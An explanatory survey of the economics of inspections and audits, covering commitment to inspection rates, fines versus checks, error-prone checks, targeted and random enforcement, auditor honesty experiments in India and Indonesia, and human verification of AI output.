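Delegating audits is useful when outsiders can verify only the overall features of the audits. In *Delegation as Commitment*, Melumad and Mookherjee (1989) consider a government that can commit to these features of its tax audits but not to how it divides the budget among taxpayers, because the public cannot observe the division. If the government keeps control of the division, it usually does worse than it would with full commitment. It can do as well if it delegates the division to a manager under a simple pay scheme based on the overall features. The manager then has a personal reason to carry out audits that the government would be tempted to drop.

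This is harder with hundreds of auditors than with one manager. *Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing* (Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet, 2012) starts from a known result about the policy that raises the most tax. The authority picks a threshold, audits firms that report below it often enough that none of them wants to cheat, and never audits anyone else. Firms that cheat all report exactly the threshold, so auditors never catch them. Auditors paid for catching cheats will therefore ignore the policy and audit firms at the threshold, while auditors whose pay doesn't depend on catching cheats will do as little as possible. A bonus based on total revenue might work for a single manager, but it gives an individual auditor almost no incentive because one person's audits barely affect the total.

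Di Porto and colleagues then fitted a model to audit records from INPS, the Italian agency that collects labour taxes. The records were consistent with auditors trying to catch as many cheats as possible. Switching to the threshold policy would have raised revenue by only about 5%, partly because the agency was already collecting more than 80% of the theoretical maximum. These figures depend on the model, since INPS chose whom to audit and the true incomes of unaudited firms are unknown. Still, they suggest that an agency can do reasonably well without solving its commitment problem.

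The factory's inspector gains far more, cutting its loss by four fifths. In that game, the gain from commitment is c × F/(g + F), the cost of a visit multiplied by the share of days on which a committed inspector can skip the visit. Commitment is therefore most valuable when visits are expensive and infrequent visits are enough to deter the factory. If a visit cost almost nothing, the inspector could visit every day and would gain little from commitment.

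### Does the other side see the commitment?

So far the factory has known the announced rate and that it was binding. Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that if the second player sees the first player's choice with even a tiny amount of noise, the advantage of moving first disappears.

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tests this reasoning with a game in which two firms share a market. The leader either expands or holds back, and the follower then either gives way or stands firm. The table shows their earnings in German marks, with the leader's first.

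| | Follower gives way | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader expands** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader holds back** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice, the leader expands, the follower gives way, and the leader earns 4.80. If the follower sees nothing, holding back is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the follower stands firm and the leader earns 3.20. In a third case, the follower gets a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. If she is certain that the leader has expanded, she will dismiss any report to the contrary as an error and give way regardless. But the leader would then hold back and earn 6.40, so her belief would be wrong. In the only equilibrium without randomising, she ignores the report and the leader earns 3.20.

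An inspector's commitment is especially vulnerable to this problem if the factory can observe only the visits. Even if the inspector really does visit with a 20% chance each day, about 11% of ten-day periods will pass without a visit. If the factory fully trusted the inspector's word, it would attribute any gap to chance, and the inspector could save money by visiting less often. A factory that realises this has no reason to fully trust the inspector, so it needs a way to verify the odds on the roulette wheel.

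van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion holds only if players never randomise. They showed that his game also has a mixed equilibrium that is close to the outcome with perfect observation when the noise is small. In Huck and Müller's version with 1% noise, the leader expands 99% of the time. The follower gives way whenever the report says that the leader has expanded, and about half the time when it says the opposite. Because the leader really does hold back occasionally, the follower has a reason to pay attention to the report.

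The results supported van Damme and Hurkens's prediction over Bagwell's. Huck and Müller had 20 leaders and 20 followers in each version of the game, and everyone played five rounds, never meeting the same opponent twice. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 leaders expanded in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14, so leaders started out behaving roughly as Bagwell predicted but moved away from his prediction as they learned.

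A similar dispute concerns observation that is accurate but costs something. A follower who feels sure of what the leader has done will not pay to find out, and a leader gains nothing by committing if nobody is watching. Vardy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, found that any cost, however small, destroys the leader's advantage in every equilibrium where players do not randomise. *The Fragility of Commitment* extends the result to several standard models of competition between firms, but also finds that the advantage returns if players are not fully rational.

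Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, object that these results require the follower to be certain what the leader will do. A follower with even a slight doubt about the leader's preferences or good sense has a reason to look, which gives the leader a reason to commit. This seems right for inspections, since agencies differ in their budgets and zeal, and few factory managers would claim to know the inspection rate without asking.

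A more practical worry is that people may guess the probability of detection from something else they can see, such as the size of the fine. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) tested this online with 675 participants in Germany, in groups of three. One member of each group could take 1,500 points that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. Another chose the probability of detection, from 25% to 85%, with higher probabilities costing more. Depending on the version, the fine was set by that same member, by the third member or by a random draw. The potential taker knew the fine but not the probability, and could earn money by guessing the probability correctly.

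The guess about the chance of detection mattered to anyone deciding whether to take the money. With a fine of 1,300 points, taking it would gain 380 points on average if the chance was 40%, and lose 460 if it was 70%. When a person had chosen the fine, higher fines went with more monitoring. Potential takers' guesses did not reflect this. In each version, their average guess differed by about 5 percentage points or less between the lowest and highest fines. About a third of them expected more monitoring with higher fines, and another third expected less.

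Takers took the money less often when the fine was higher. But those who paid for extra monitoring got little deterrence from it, because the takers did not know about it. Each group played only once, so the experiment cannot show whether people would learn the true monitoring rate from experience. It does suggest that an inspector who wants a high rate to deter people should publish the rate rather than rely on a stiff fine to signal it.

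### What a check saves

Kovařík, who also worked on the story of Alice and Bobble, uses another example to show how checks and commitments work together. Alice wants Bob to deliver a valuable package, but Bob could steal it. If neither can commit to anything, she doesn't hire him. Kovařík measures the strength of a commitment by how much a person would give up to keep their word. Bob can win Alice's trust by promising not to steal, but he must be willing to give up 900 to keep that promise. Alice could instead threaten to beat him up if he steals, but she would risk prison, so she would have to be willing to give up 100,000 to carry out the threat.

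Now suppose Bob delivers packages by robot, and Alice can pay a programmer friend $100 to look through the robot's code for signs of bad intent. The option to check does not guarantee an honest robot, because Alice, like the factory's inspector, will be tempted to save the money. But if she pays her friend in advance and shows Bob the receipt, his best response is always to send an honest robot. The receipt proves to Bob that she has already spent the money. Alice needs to resist a temptation of only $100, which is a ninth of what Bob would have to resist and a thousandth of what her threat would require her to resist.

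Kovařík proposes measuring the usefulness of evaluation in general by how much it lowers the cost of reaching a good outcome. First choose the outcome, then find how strong each available tool would have to be to make it an equilibrium, and work out what that strength would cost. The value of evaluation is the difference in cost between the cheapest combination of tools that includes it and the cheapest one that does not. An advantage of this measure is that it counts what a check makes possible alongside other tools, even if the check achieves little alone. It also helps a regulator see where a subsidy would achieve the most, since covering Alice's $100 may be cheaper than paying Bob enough to keep him honest.

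However, the strength of a commitment is a poor guide to its cost. Alice's threat requires enormous resolve, but if Bob believes it, she never has to carry it out, so it costs her nothing. The check needs little resolve but costs $100 for every delivery. Kovařík therefore prices each level of strength separately. In one illustration, a casual promise is free and holds against temptations of up to 5, a lawyer's contract costs $100 and holds up to 100,000, and no commitment holds against anything larger. At those prices, Bob could sign a contract not to steal for $100, exactly what Alice would pay for the check, so checking would save nothing. If the contract cost $1,000, checking would save up to $900 per delivery. The value of checking therefore depends on the price and availability of the alternatives, which are much harder to estimate for a new technology than for parcel delivery.

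The measure also excludes partial success, because it is based on what it would take to guarantee the good outcome. By this measure, a check that Alice cannot commit to has no value unless another tool makes the good outcome certain. Yet she and Bob are both better off with such a check than without one, even though Bob sometimes steals. Similarly, the river is much cleaner when the factory dumps on one day in ten than when it dumps every day. When the good outcome cannot be guaranteed, comparing average payoffs with and without the check is more informative.

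## What checking costs and how much of it to buy

So far, each visit has cost the inspector 5 and correctly shown whether the factory complied. Real visits may also hold up production while staff look for paperwork, and monitoring can sap motivation or invade privacy. Inspectors miss some violations and accuse some factories that complied. They may also take bribes or write reports without visiting, so somebody has to pay for checks on them as well. Someone who tests an AI agent by simulating it has to pay for the simulation.

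Some of these costs do not deter violations. An hour's delay costs the factory the same whether or not it has been dumping, so the delay gives it no reason to stop. If each visit costs the factory 3 and the inspector 5, the total cost is 8, and an agency that considers only its own budget will undervalue any method that needs fewer visits.

### Higher fines instead of more checks

The obvious way to reduce the number of inspections is to raise the fine. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) adds up three losses to society: the net harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. The best policy is the mix of detection and punishment that minimises their total. A fine costs society almost nothing, because someone else receives what the offender pays. Prison costs society more than it costs the prisoner, because taxpayers also pay for guards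 and buildings.

If offenders care only about the average penalty, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine leaves the number of offences unchanged and saves money on police and courts. This step can be repeated, so the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of an enormous fine. The factory's inspector can make nearly the same trade, with fewer visits and a larger fine, if it can commit to a visiting rate.

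| Factory's loss if caught, F | Visiting rate that deters dumping | Inspector's daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 1.00 |
| 90 | 10% | 0.50 |
| 490 | 2% | 0.10 |
| 990 | 1% | 0.05 |

Becker gave several reasons not to go this far. One is that some offenders like risk. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 costs the same on average as a 10% chance of losing 100, but a gambler minds it less, so moving to rarer, heavier fines would increase crime. Becker thought that most serious offenders were like this, because early estimates for seven American felonies usually found that crime responded more to the chance of conviction than to the length of the sentence. But the same pattern would appear if offenders gave little thought to the later years of a long sentence. Cautious people, however, are deterred more by rare, heavy fines than by frequent, light ones with the same average cost.

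Judges and juries may also refuse to convict when the punishment seems too harsh. English law once prescribed death for many lesser crimes, but the courts seldom carried it out. A society may also dislike a system that punishes one polluter in a hundred severely and leaves the rest unpunished.

Fines are also limited, because a factory cannot pay more than it owns and the law often caps fines below that. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, note that many American states cap penalties for environmental violations, for example at $5,000 a day. Once the fine is at its maximum, the regulator can increase deterrence only through more checks or better ones.

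### Checks that make mistakes

Suppose a visit catches only a share d of violations and wrongly fines a share f of the factories that comply. A wrongly fined factory loses F, just as a guilty one does. If the inspector visits with probability p, dumping earns the factory g − pd(g + F) on average, while complying now earns it −pfF instead of 0. Complying is at least as good when

p ≥ g / (d(g + F) − fF).

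Missed violations make dumping less risky, and false alarms make complying riskier. Both errors reduce the difference in risk between the two, so the inspector has to visit more often to deter dumping. The numbers below are for g = 10 and F = 40.

| Quality of the check | Visiting rate needed | Inspector's daily cost | Honest factory's daily loss from wrong fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20% | 1.00 | 0 |
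| Catches half of violations | 40% | 2.00 | 0 |
| Catches half, wrongly fines 10% of compliers | 48% | 2.38 | 1.90 |

An inspector using the worst of these checks could pay up to 11.90 for a perfect visit, instead of 5 for a faulty one, and be no worse off. Money can therefore be better spent on more accurate instruments than on more visits. If the check catches half of violations and wrongly fines more than 37.5% of compliers, more visits will not stop the dumping, because the factory prefers to dump even when the inspector comes every day.

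Raising the fine still reduces the visits needed when checks are sometimes wrong, but it leaves the honest factory worse off. If F rises from 40 to 490, the necessary visiting rate falls from 48% to 5%, while the honest factory's average loss rises from 1.90 a day to 2.44. That loss now comes as a fine of 490 about once every 200 days. A factory that earns less than 2.44 a day by operating honestly would do better to close. Becker's trade looks much less attractive when innocent people sometimes pay the fine.

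The inspector could protect honest factories by repeating the test and fining only when both results are positive. If the two tests err independently, the share of visits to honest factories that end in a fine drops from 10% to 1%. But requiring two positives catches only a quarter of violations instead of half, so with F at 40 the inspector has to visit on 83% of days. The honest factory's loss falls to 0.33 a day, while the inspector pays for almost twice as many visits, plus the second tests.

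### Where to stop, and whom to visit

The number of visits worth buying depends on how many offenders one more visit would deter. Suppose that in a district of 100 factories, dumping would be worth 2 a day to 60 of them, 10 a day to another 30, and 60 a day to the last 10. Any factory caught dumping would end up 40 worse off, and undetected dumping does damage of 20. Visits are accurate and cost 5 each.

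| Daily chance of a visit | Factories that dump | Cost of visits | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 40 | 25 | 760 | 785 |
| 21% | 10 | 105 | 158 | 263 |
| 61% | 0 | 305 | 0 | 305 |

If every factory must face the same inspection rate, the best choice is 21%, and ten factories go on dumping. Stopping them would take 40 more visits a day, which would cost 200 and prevent only 158 in damage. An inspector who can tell the three groups of factories apart can visit them at rates of 5%, 21% and 61%, which takes about 15 visits a day, costs 77 and stops all the dumping.

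A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this knowledge can matter. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator on a sample of 960 industrial plants, according to the research centre J-PAL. They doubled the inspection rate for a treatment group and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that visits the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The factor of three depends on the model, but the experiment measured the weak effect of the random visits directly. The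 regulator was far from well informed, and they also estimate that better monitoring would have cut emissions further.

### Checking only bad news

What people say about themselves is sometimes the best clue about whom to check. Suppose an investor puts 100 into a business that is equally likely to earn 80 in a bad year or 200 in a good one. Only the owner sees the earnings, and she has no other money. An audit costs the investor 10 and reveals the actual earnings. Without audits, the owner would claim a bad year every time. Economists call this problem costly state verification, after Robert Townsend's 1979 paper *Optimal contracts and competitive markets with costly state verification*.

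Suppose first that audits follow a fixed rule, so that each possible report either always brings an audit or never does. All reports that don't bring an audit must require the same payment, because otherwise the owner would choose the one with the lowest. The result is much like an ordinary loan, in which the owner pays a fixed sum, and if she says she can't, the investor audits her and takes whatever the business has, as in a bankruptcy. The investor breaks even with a fixed payment of 130, receiving 130 in a good year and 80 minus the cost of the audit in a bad one. Audits cost an average of 5 a year, and the owner keeps an average of 35.

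*Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, by Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png (1989), is the standard reference on the case for random audits. In this example, the investor could audit only 40% of bad-year claims and take everything if an audit shows that the owner lied. She then breaks even with a good-year payment of 124, which leaves an honest owner with 76. A liar hands over 80 and keeps 120 if not audited and nothing if audited, for an average of 72. The owner still does better by being honest, the average cost of audits falls from 5 to 2, and the owner's average income rises to 38. The fixed rule wasted money because a guaranteed audit deterred lying far more than necessary.

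As in Becker's trade-off, a severe penalty replaces frequent checks, and the scheme has the same weakness. If the law let a caught liar keep 60, the investor would have to audit at least 80% of bad-year claims. The scheme also works only if the investor can commit to it, as with the factory inspector's announced visiting rate.

### Checking past offenders more

An inspector can also use a firm's record to decide how often to check it. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed sorting firms into a lenient group and a strict one, with more frequent inspections and higher fines in the strict group. A firm caught violating in the lenient group moves to the strict one. Once there, it has some chance of moving back each time an inspection finds it complying.

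Cason and Gangadharan tested this scheme in the laboratory. In their lenient group, the chance of an inspection was 20% and the fine was 50. In the strict group, the chance was 50% and the fine was 300. In one version, complying cost 200 per round. A violator in the strict group paid an average of only 150 in fines, so someone who thought about one round at a time would never have complied.

But a violator also stays in the strict group. After each round there was a 90% chance of another, so a player who always violated there could expect to pay a total of 1,500. If a clean inspection gives a 90% chance of release, a player who complies until release and then violates in the lenient group until caught again can expect to pay only about 877. If the chance of release is 10%, the same plan costs about 1,737, so always violating is cheaper. The prospect of lighter treatment can therefore add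 to the force of a limited fine, an effect economists call leverage.

The scheme achieves partial compliance with few inspections. With a 90% chance of release, the theory predicts that in the long run about 69% of firms will be in the lenient group and violate, while the other 31% will be in the stricter group and comply. On average, the inspector checks 29% of firms per round. If every firm faced that same chance of inspection and a fine of 300 if caught violating, the expected fine would be about 88. Complying costs 200, so no firm would comply.

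The subjects, 114 students at Purdue University, each made 61 choices. In the lenient group they mostly violated, as the theory predicts. The table shows what the strict group did.

| Cost of complying | Chance of release after a clean inspection | Predicted violations | Actual violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| 100 | 90% | 0% | 18% |
| 200 | 10% | 100% | 49% |
| 200 | 90% | 0% | 37% |
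| 375 | 10% | 100% | 81% |
| 375 | 90% | 100% | 64% |

A better chance of release reduced violations at every cost, even at 375, where it should have made no difference. But it never produced the predicted jump from always violating to never violating. Cason and Gangadharan explain this with a model in which people usually choose the more profitable option and make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more. They found no sign that caution about risk played a part. A computer carried out the inspections, so the experiment doesn't show whether a real agency would stick to the scheme, but they cite a study in which American pulp and paper mills caught violating faced more frequent inspections for the next three to six months.

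False alarms are especially dangerous when inspectors rely on records. Joseph Greenberg's 1984 version of the scheme has a third group, for habitual offenders, that no firm can leave. In theory, this greatly reduces violations. But if inspectors sometimes mistake a compliant firm for a violator, every firm eventually lands in the third group, and the agency has to inspect all of them in every period.

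### What audits achieved in Indonesian villages

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, measured both the effect and the cost of audits. The experiment covered 608 villages on Java that were about to build gravel roads with government money, typically about $8,800 per village. Normally a village had a 4% chance of an audit by the central government. After the villages had received their budgets but before they started building, Olken told 283 of them, chosen at random, that they were certain to be audited. The auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

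To estimate how much money had disappeared, engineers dug holes in the finished roads to measure the sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the estimated cost with what each village said it had spent. He also built four short test roads, where nobody stole anything, to find out how much material is normally lost during construction.

The share of spending that was missing was 19.2% in villages expecting an audit, compared with 27.7% in the others. A difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if audits had no effect. The difference was clearer when Olken included culverts and other small works, but smaller and statistically insignificant in one alternative analysis of the roads alone. Some villages also had an audit during construction, but they did no better than those audited only after the engineers had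 measured the road. The reduction therefore seems to have come from the threat of an audit rather than from any corrections the auditors demanded.

Even so, nearly a fifth of the money went missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly faulty procedures, such as missing receipts or tenders not put in writing, and rarely enough to prosecute anyone. In the formula above, the visiting rate was 100% but d, the chance that a visit led to a penalty, was low. Officials also gave more jobs on the project to their relatives, which the auditors did not look into.

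An audit cost $335 per village, plus $31 worth of villagers' time at meetings, and reduced theft by $468. Olken suspects that a lower audit rate would be even more cost-effective, because cost rises in proportion to the number of audits, while a 50% or even a 25% chance of an audit might achieve most of the deterrence. He did not test this, and it depends on how many officials the lower chance would deter, as in the district of 100 factories.

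He also tried having the villagers do the checking. He handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained how they had spent the money. This raised attendance by about 40% but had little effect on the total amount missing. Theft from wages fell, while theft of materials did not. A labourer has good reason to make sure he gets his own pay, but a thicker layer of gravel benefits everyone a little, so each villager can leave the complaining to someone else.

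### Keeping the inspector honest

In Gujarat, highly polluting plants must submit an audit every year, and until recently each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. Repeat measurements showed that 29% of audit readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it.

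The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose half of the plants, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid those auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

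False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so an accurate report put them at the greatest risk.

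The experiment cannot show which change mattered most because all the changes were introduced together. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this helped, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues (2013) argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, for instance, an auditor could take the higher fee from the fund and a bribe from the plant. The old audits were cheap per visit but nearly useless for enforcement, and the regulator hardly read them. Paying almost twice as much and rechecking one reading in five produced information that changed what plants did.

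### Checking work done by AI

Checking an AI system's output also takes human effort. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand or hand it to an AI system, and who can then either accept the AI's result or check it. A worker who finds an error redoes the task. The employer sees only whether the task succeeded, and usually has more at stake than the worker.

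In the main illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12. The employer also bears 30% of the worker's effort costs. Suppose the worker's effort cost for doing the task by hand is 2, and a skilled checker finds it worthwhile to look hard enough to catch 59% of the AI system's errors.

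| How the worker does the task | Success rate | Worker's average payoff | Employer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| With AI, without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| With AI, skilled checker | 80% | 4.1 | 8.6 |

A worker who is bad at spotting errors gains too little from checking to bother. He hands the task to AI and accepts whatever comes back, which saves him effort but leaves his employer worse off. A worker who is good at checking makes both himself and his employer better off. The two workers would have been equally valuable before AI arrived, when only their ability to do the task mattered. Huang and colleagues also show that a small difference in skill can move a worker from doing everything by hand to delegating everything.

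A more reliable AI system can lead to worse results. For example, another poor checker can do the task by hand at a cost of only 1.2. When the AI system is 65% reliable, he prefers to do the work himself and succeeds 75% of the time. When it is 70% reliable, he delegates without checking, and his success rate drops to 70%. This loss disappears once the AI system is more reliable than he is, although checking could still catch some of its errors.

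The model assumes that workers weigh effort against reward correctly, so it does not show how common the problem is. Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 45% of cases. With AI, that fell to 39%, and the clinician took about a third less time. This is consistent with the model, but the gap is only two cases.

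An employer that can observe checking can pay for it directly, and in the model this leads more workers to check. Paying more for successful results has mixed effects because workers respond to it differently. Paying for speed is likely to backfire. HKU's *The Verification Shift* (2026) warns that reviewers rewarded mainly for speed will tend to approve whatever they see, and that real checking takes up the time of experienced staff, who are in shortest supply. Experienced staff may become even scarcer, because people learn to spot errors partly by doing entry-level work, and Christian Catalini argues in an MIT Sloan article that AI is taking over those jobs.

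## When to check, and how predictably

An inspector who can make only a few visits must also decide when to make them. In 1962 Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, studied this problem for arms control, where there are fewer inspections than periods to cover. In his model, the other side sees each inspection, so it always knows how many are left.

### A few visits over many days

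The smallest case is the two-day game from the discussion of commitment, with one visit and at most one violation, but with simpler payoffs. The inspectee gets 1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a detected one, and 0 if it commits no violation. The inspector loses whatever the inspectee gains, so the table shows only the inspectee's payoff.

| | Inspectee behaves on day one | Inspectee violates on day one |
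|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits on day one** | 1 | −1 |
| **Inspector waits** | 0 | 1 |

The top-left entry is 1 because the inspector has used the only visit, so the inspectee can safely violate on day two. If the inspector waits, the visit on day two is certain, and an inspectee that has complied so far will keep complying.

Suppose the inspector visits on day one with probability p. Violating that day earns the inspectee 1 − 2p on average, and waiting earns it p. The two are equal when p = 1/3. If the inspectee violates on day one with probability q, the inspector loses 1 − 2q on average by visiting and q by waiting. These are equal when q = 1/3. In equilibrium the inspectee gains 1/3 on average.

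The inspector saves the visit for day two with probability 2/3, because an early visit leaves day two uninspected. If the inspector chose the day by tossing a coin, the inspectee would wait and gain 1/2 on average. If the inspectee could not see the visits, a coin toss would be the right choice, and violating would gain the inspectee nothing on average. Being able to watch the inspector is therefore worth 1/3 to the inspectee.

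Von Stengel solved the game for any number of days n and visits m. If a caught violator loses b times what it would have gained, an inspectee planning one violation gains on average

C(n − 1, m) / (b^m C(n, 0) + b^(m−1) C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m days out of n. Over ten days the formula gives these values.

| Visits in ten days | Average gain if the penalty equals the reward | Average gain if the penalty is four times the reward |
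|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

A single visit is equally likely on every day except the last, when it is 1 + b times as likely as on any other day. With the larger penalty, the probability is 7% on each of the first nine days and 36% on the tenth. The heavier the penalty, the longer the inspector should hold back the visit, because an unused visit still deters violations.

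Von Stengel also lets the inspectee violate several times for different rewards. A country stealing nuclear material, for example, might gain most from the theft that completes a bomb. The inspector's best schedule doesn't depend on what the inspectee has already done, provided that the penalty is always the same multiple of the reward at stake. This matters because the inspector usually can't tell what happened on days without a visit, and so couldn't follow a schedule that depended on earlier violations. With three days, one visit and a penalty equal to the reward, the inspector visits on the first day 25% of the time, whether the inspectee plans one violation or two. But the inspectee violates on the first day 25% of the time if it plans one violation and 42% if it plans two. If the inspector can commit to this schedule, the inspectee complies fully while visits remain.

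### Announcing where the patrols will be

When an inspector can make only a few checks, announcing them can deter more than hiding them. Suppose a road has ten stretches, and on each one a driver gains 10 by speeding but ends up 40 worse off if there is a patrol. As with the factory, a 20% chance of a patrol is enough to deter. If the police can cover only one stretch and hide which one, the chance is 10% and the driver speeds on all ten. If they announce the location, the driver slows down there. With three patrols, hiding the locations works better, because a 30% chance stops the speeding on all ten stretches, whereas announcing them would stop it on only three.

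Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, applies this reasoning to exams, which can cover only part of a course. Pupils who find learning hard may give up if the questions could be about anything, so the teacher should tell them exactly what to study. Pupils who learn easily will study more if they don't know the questions in advance. The choice between announcing what will be checked and keeping it unpredictable therefore depends on whether the available checks would still deter when spread over everything.

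Lazear's scheme leaves the unannounced part entirely unchecked. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, study how best to divide checks among people who differ in how tempted they are but look the same to the police. In their example, 50 of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other 50 would unless they were certain to be caught. Half of each group has brown eyes and half has blue. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, all 50 tempted people commit crimes. If they announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody else, only the 25 tempted people with blue eyes do.

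The district of 100 factories described earlier shows when this works. A 5% chance of a visit deterred 60 of them, a 21% chance deterred 90, and chances in between deterred no more than 5% did. If the inspector can't tell the factories apart and can make ten visits a day, giving each factory a 10% chance of a visit leaves 40 dumping. If the inspector instead picks 31 factories by lot for a 21% chance and tells the other 69 that theirs is 5%, only about 31 dump. Leaving the other group unchecked, as in Lazear's scheme, would let the inspector visit about 48 factories at the higher rate, but about 57 would dump.

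Crackdowns like this help when a moderate increase in checking does little and a larger one does a lot. If each additional check always deterred fewer people than the one before, checking everyone at the same rate would be best. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police never need more than two groups. The people in each group must know how likely a check is, and they must not be able to switch groups easily.

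Eeckhout and colleagues tested the theory on speeding in the Belgian province of East Flanders. The police there announced radar controls on particular stretches of motorway for six-hour periods, without giving the exact place, time or direction. A driver on an announced stretch had a 20% to 24% chance of passing a radar, compared with 1% or 2% otherwise. After adjusting for traffic, the calendar and other conditions, the researchers estimate that an announcement reduced the share of speeding drivers by 2% to 16%, depending on the road and the model. On the road with the largest reduction, the share fell from 3.1% to about 2.6%.

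That is a small response to a more than tenfold rise in the risk, though some drivers presumably never heard the announcements. The data also can't show directly whether drivers' temptations have the pattern that makes crackdowns worthwhile. They do support another prediction, that a police force with more resources should crack down more often but no harder. When the police's budget for tickets more than doubled in 2002, they announced controls about five times as often as in 2000, and the chance of meeting a radar during each control stayed roughly the same.

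Drivers in Belgium could not easily switch groups, because avoiding the motorway meant taking slow country roads. A drunk driver who knows where a checkpoint is can switch more easily by taking another street. Police in Rajasthan, India, made this harder in an experiment that varied the place and frequency of checkpoints. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Drunk Drivers*, night-time accidents fell by 17% and deaths by 25%, and the effect outlasted the checks. Dilme and Garrett (2015) explain such lingering effects by the cost of moving enforcement resources. If police who have just caught someone are slow to move elsewhere, other offenders have reason to stop offending for a while.

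### Fixed dates or surprise visits

The same choice arises when an inspector keeps returning to one firm. An announced date gives the firm time to clean up for the visit and little reason to make an effort just afterwards. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) finds that how predictable inspections should be depends on their purpose. The paper studies a firm whose quality changes over time, partly by chance and partly through its own effort, and whose income depends on its reputation. A regulator commits to a schedule of inspections and publishes the results.

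If the regulator mainly wants information, it should inspect at fixed intervals. It learns more from an inspection as the last result goes out of date, and random inspections sometimes come so soon after the last one that it learns almost nothing.

If the regulator mainly wants the firm to make an effort, it should inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment. Suppose the firm's incentive to make an effort today halves for each year until the next inspection, because today's effort has less effect on what a later inspection will find. Suppose also that the firm needs at least half of the full incentive. With fixed dates, inspections can be no more than a year apart, since the incentive is weakest just after a visit. Just before the next one, the incentive is twice as strong as it needs to be. Random inspections keep it constant, and one every 17 months on average is enough.

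When both purposes matter, Varas and colleagues find that the best policy gives a firm a fixed period without inspections after each inspection. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms at once and the rest at random, with a chance of inspection that does not depend on how long a firm has waited. They suggest that this explains why aircraft get scheduled checks while restaurants get surprise visits, though these examples illustrate the theory rather than test it.

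Random visits have an advantage in the 17-month example because the effect of effort fades. Misconduct may instead leave permanent evidence, for example in a company's accounts. If every audit finds that evidence, the best audit schedule depends on how the project might end before the audit.

An audit on a fixed date can deter misconduct as well as one on a random date, and cost less. Suppose an investor funds a start-up and will cut off the money if an audit shows that the founder has been diverting it. A founder who works has a 50% chance of success each year, and no audit is needed after a success. A founder who diverts the money never succeeds. If the audit is due after exactly one year, the investor has to pay to audit an honest founder 50% of the time. If the investor instead tosses a coin to choose between one month and 23 months, a dishonest founder can still divert money for a year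 on average, so the deterrent is the same, but the investor has to pay to audit an honest founder 60% of the time.

A bank that may neglect its risks is the opposite case. Suppose a careful bank never collapses, while a neglectful one has an even chance of collapsing each year. An inspection after exactly one year has only a 50% chance of reaching a neglectful bank before it collapses, while its manager still has a job to lose. The coin toss raises that chance to 60% at the same cost, so here the surprise visit deters more. Fixed dates therefore suit work meant to bring about a success, and random dates suit work meant to prevent a disaster. If neither a success nor a disaster is possible, both timetables can do equally well. If an inspection can overlook evidence, another one soon afterwards will probably overlook it too, which is a reason to leave a gap between visits even when their timing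 is otherwise random.

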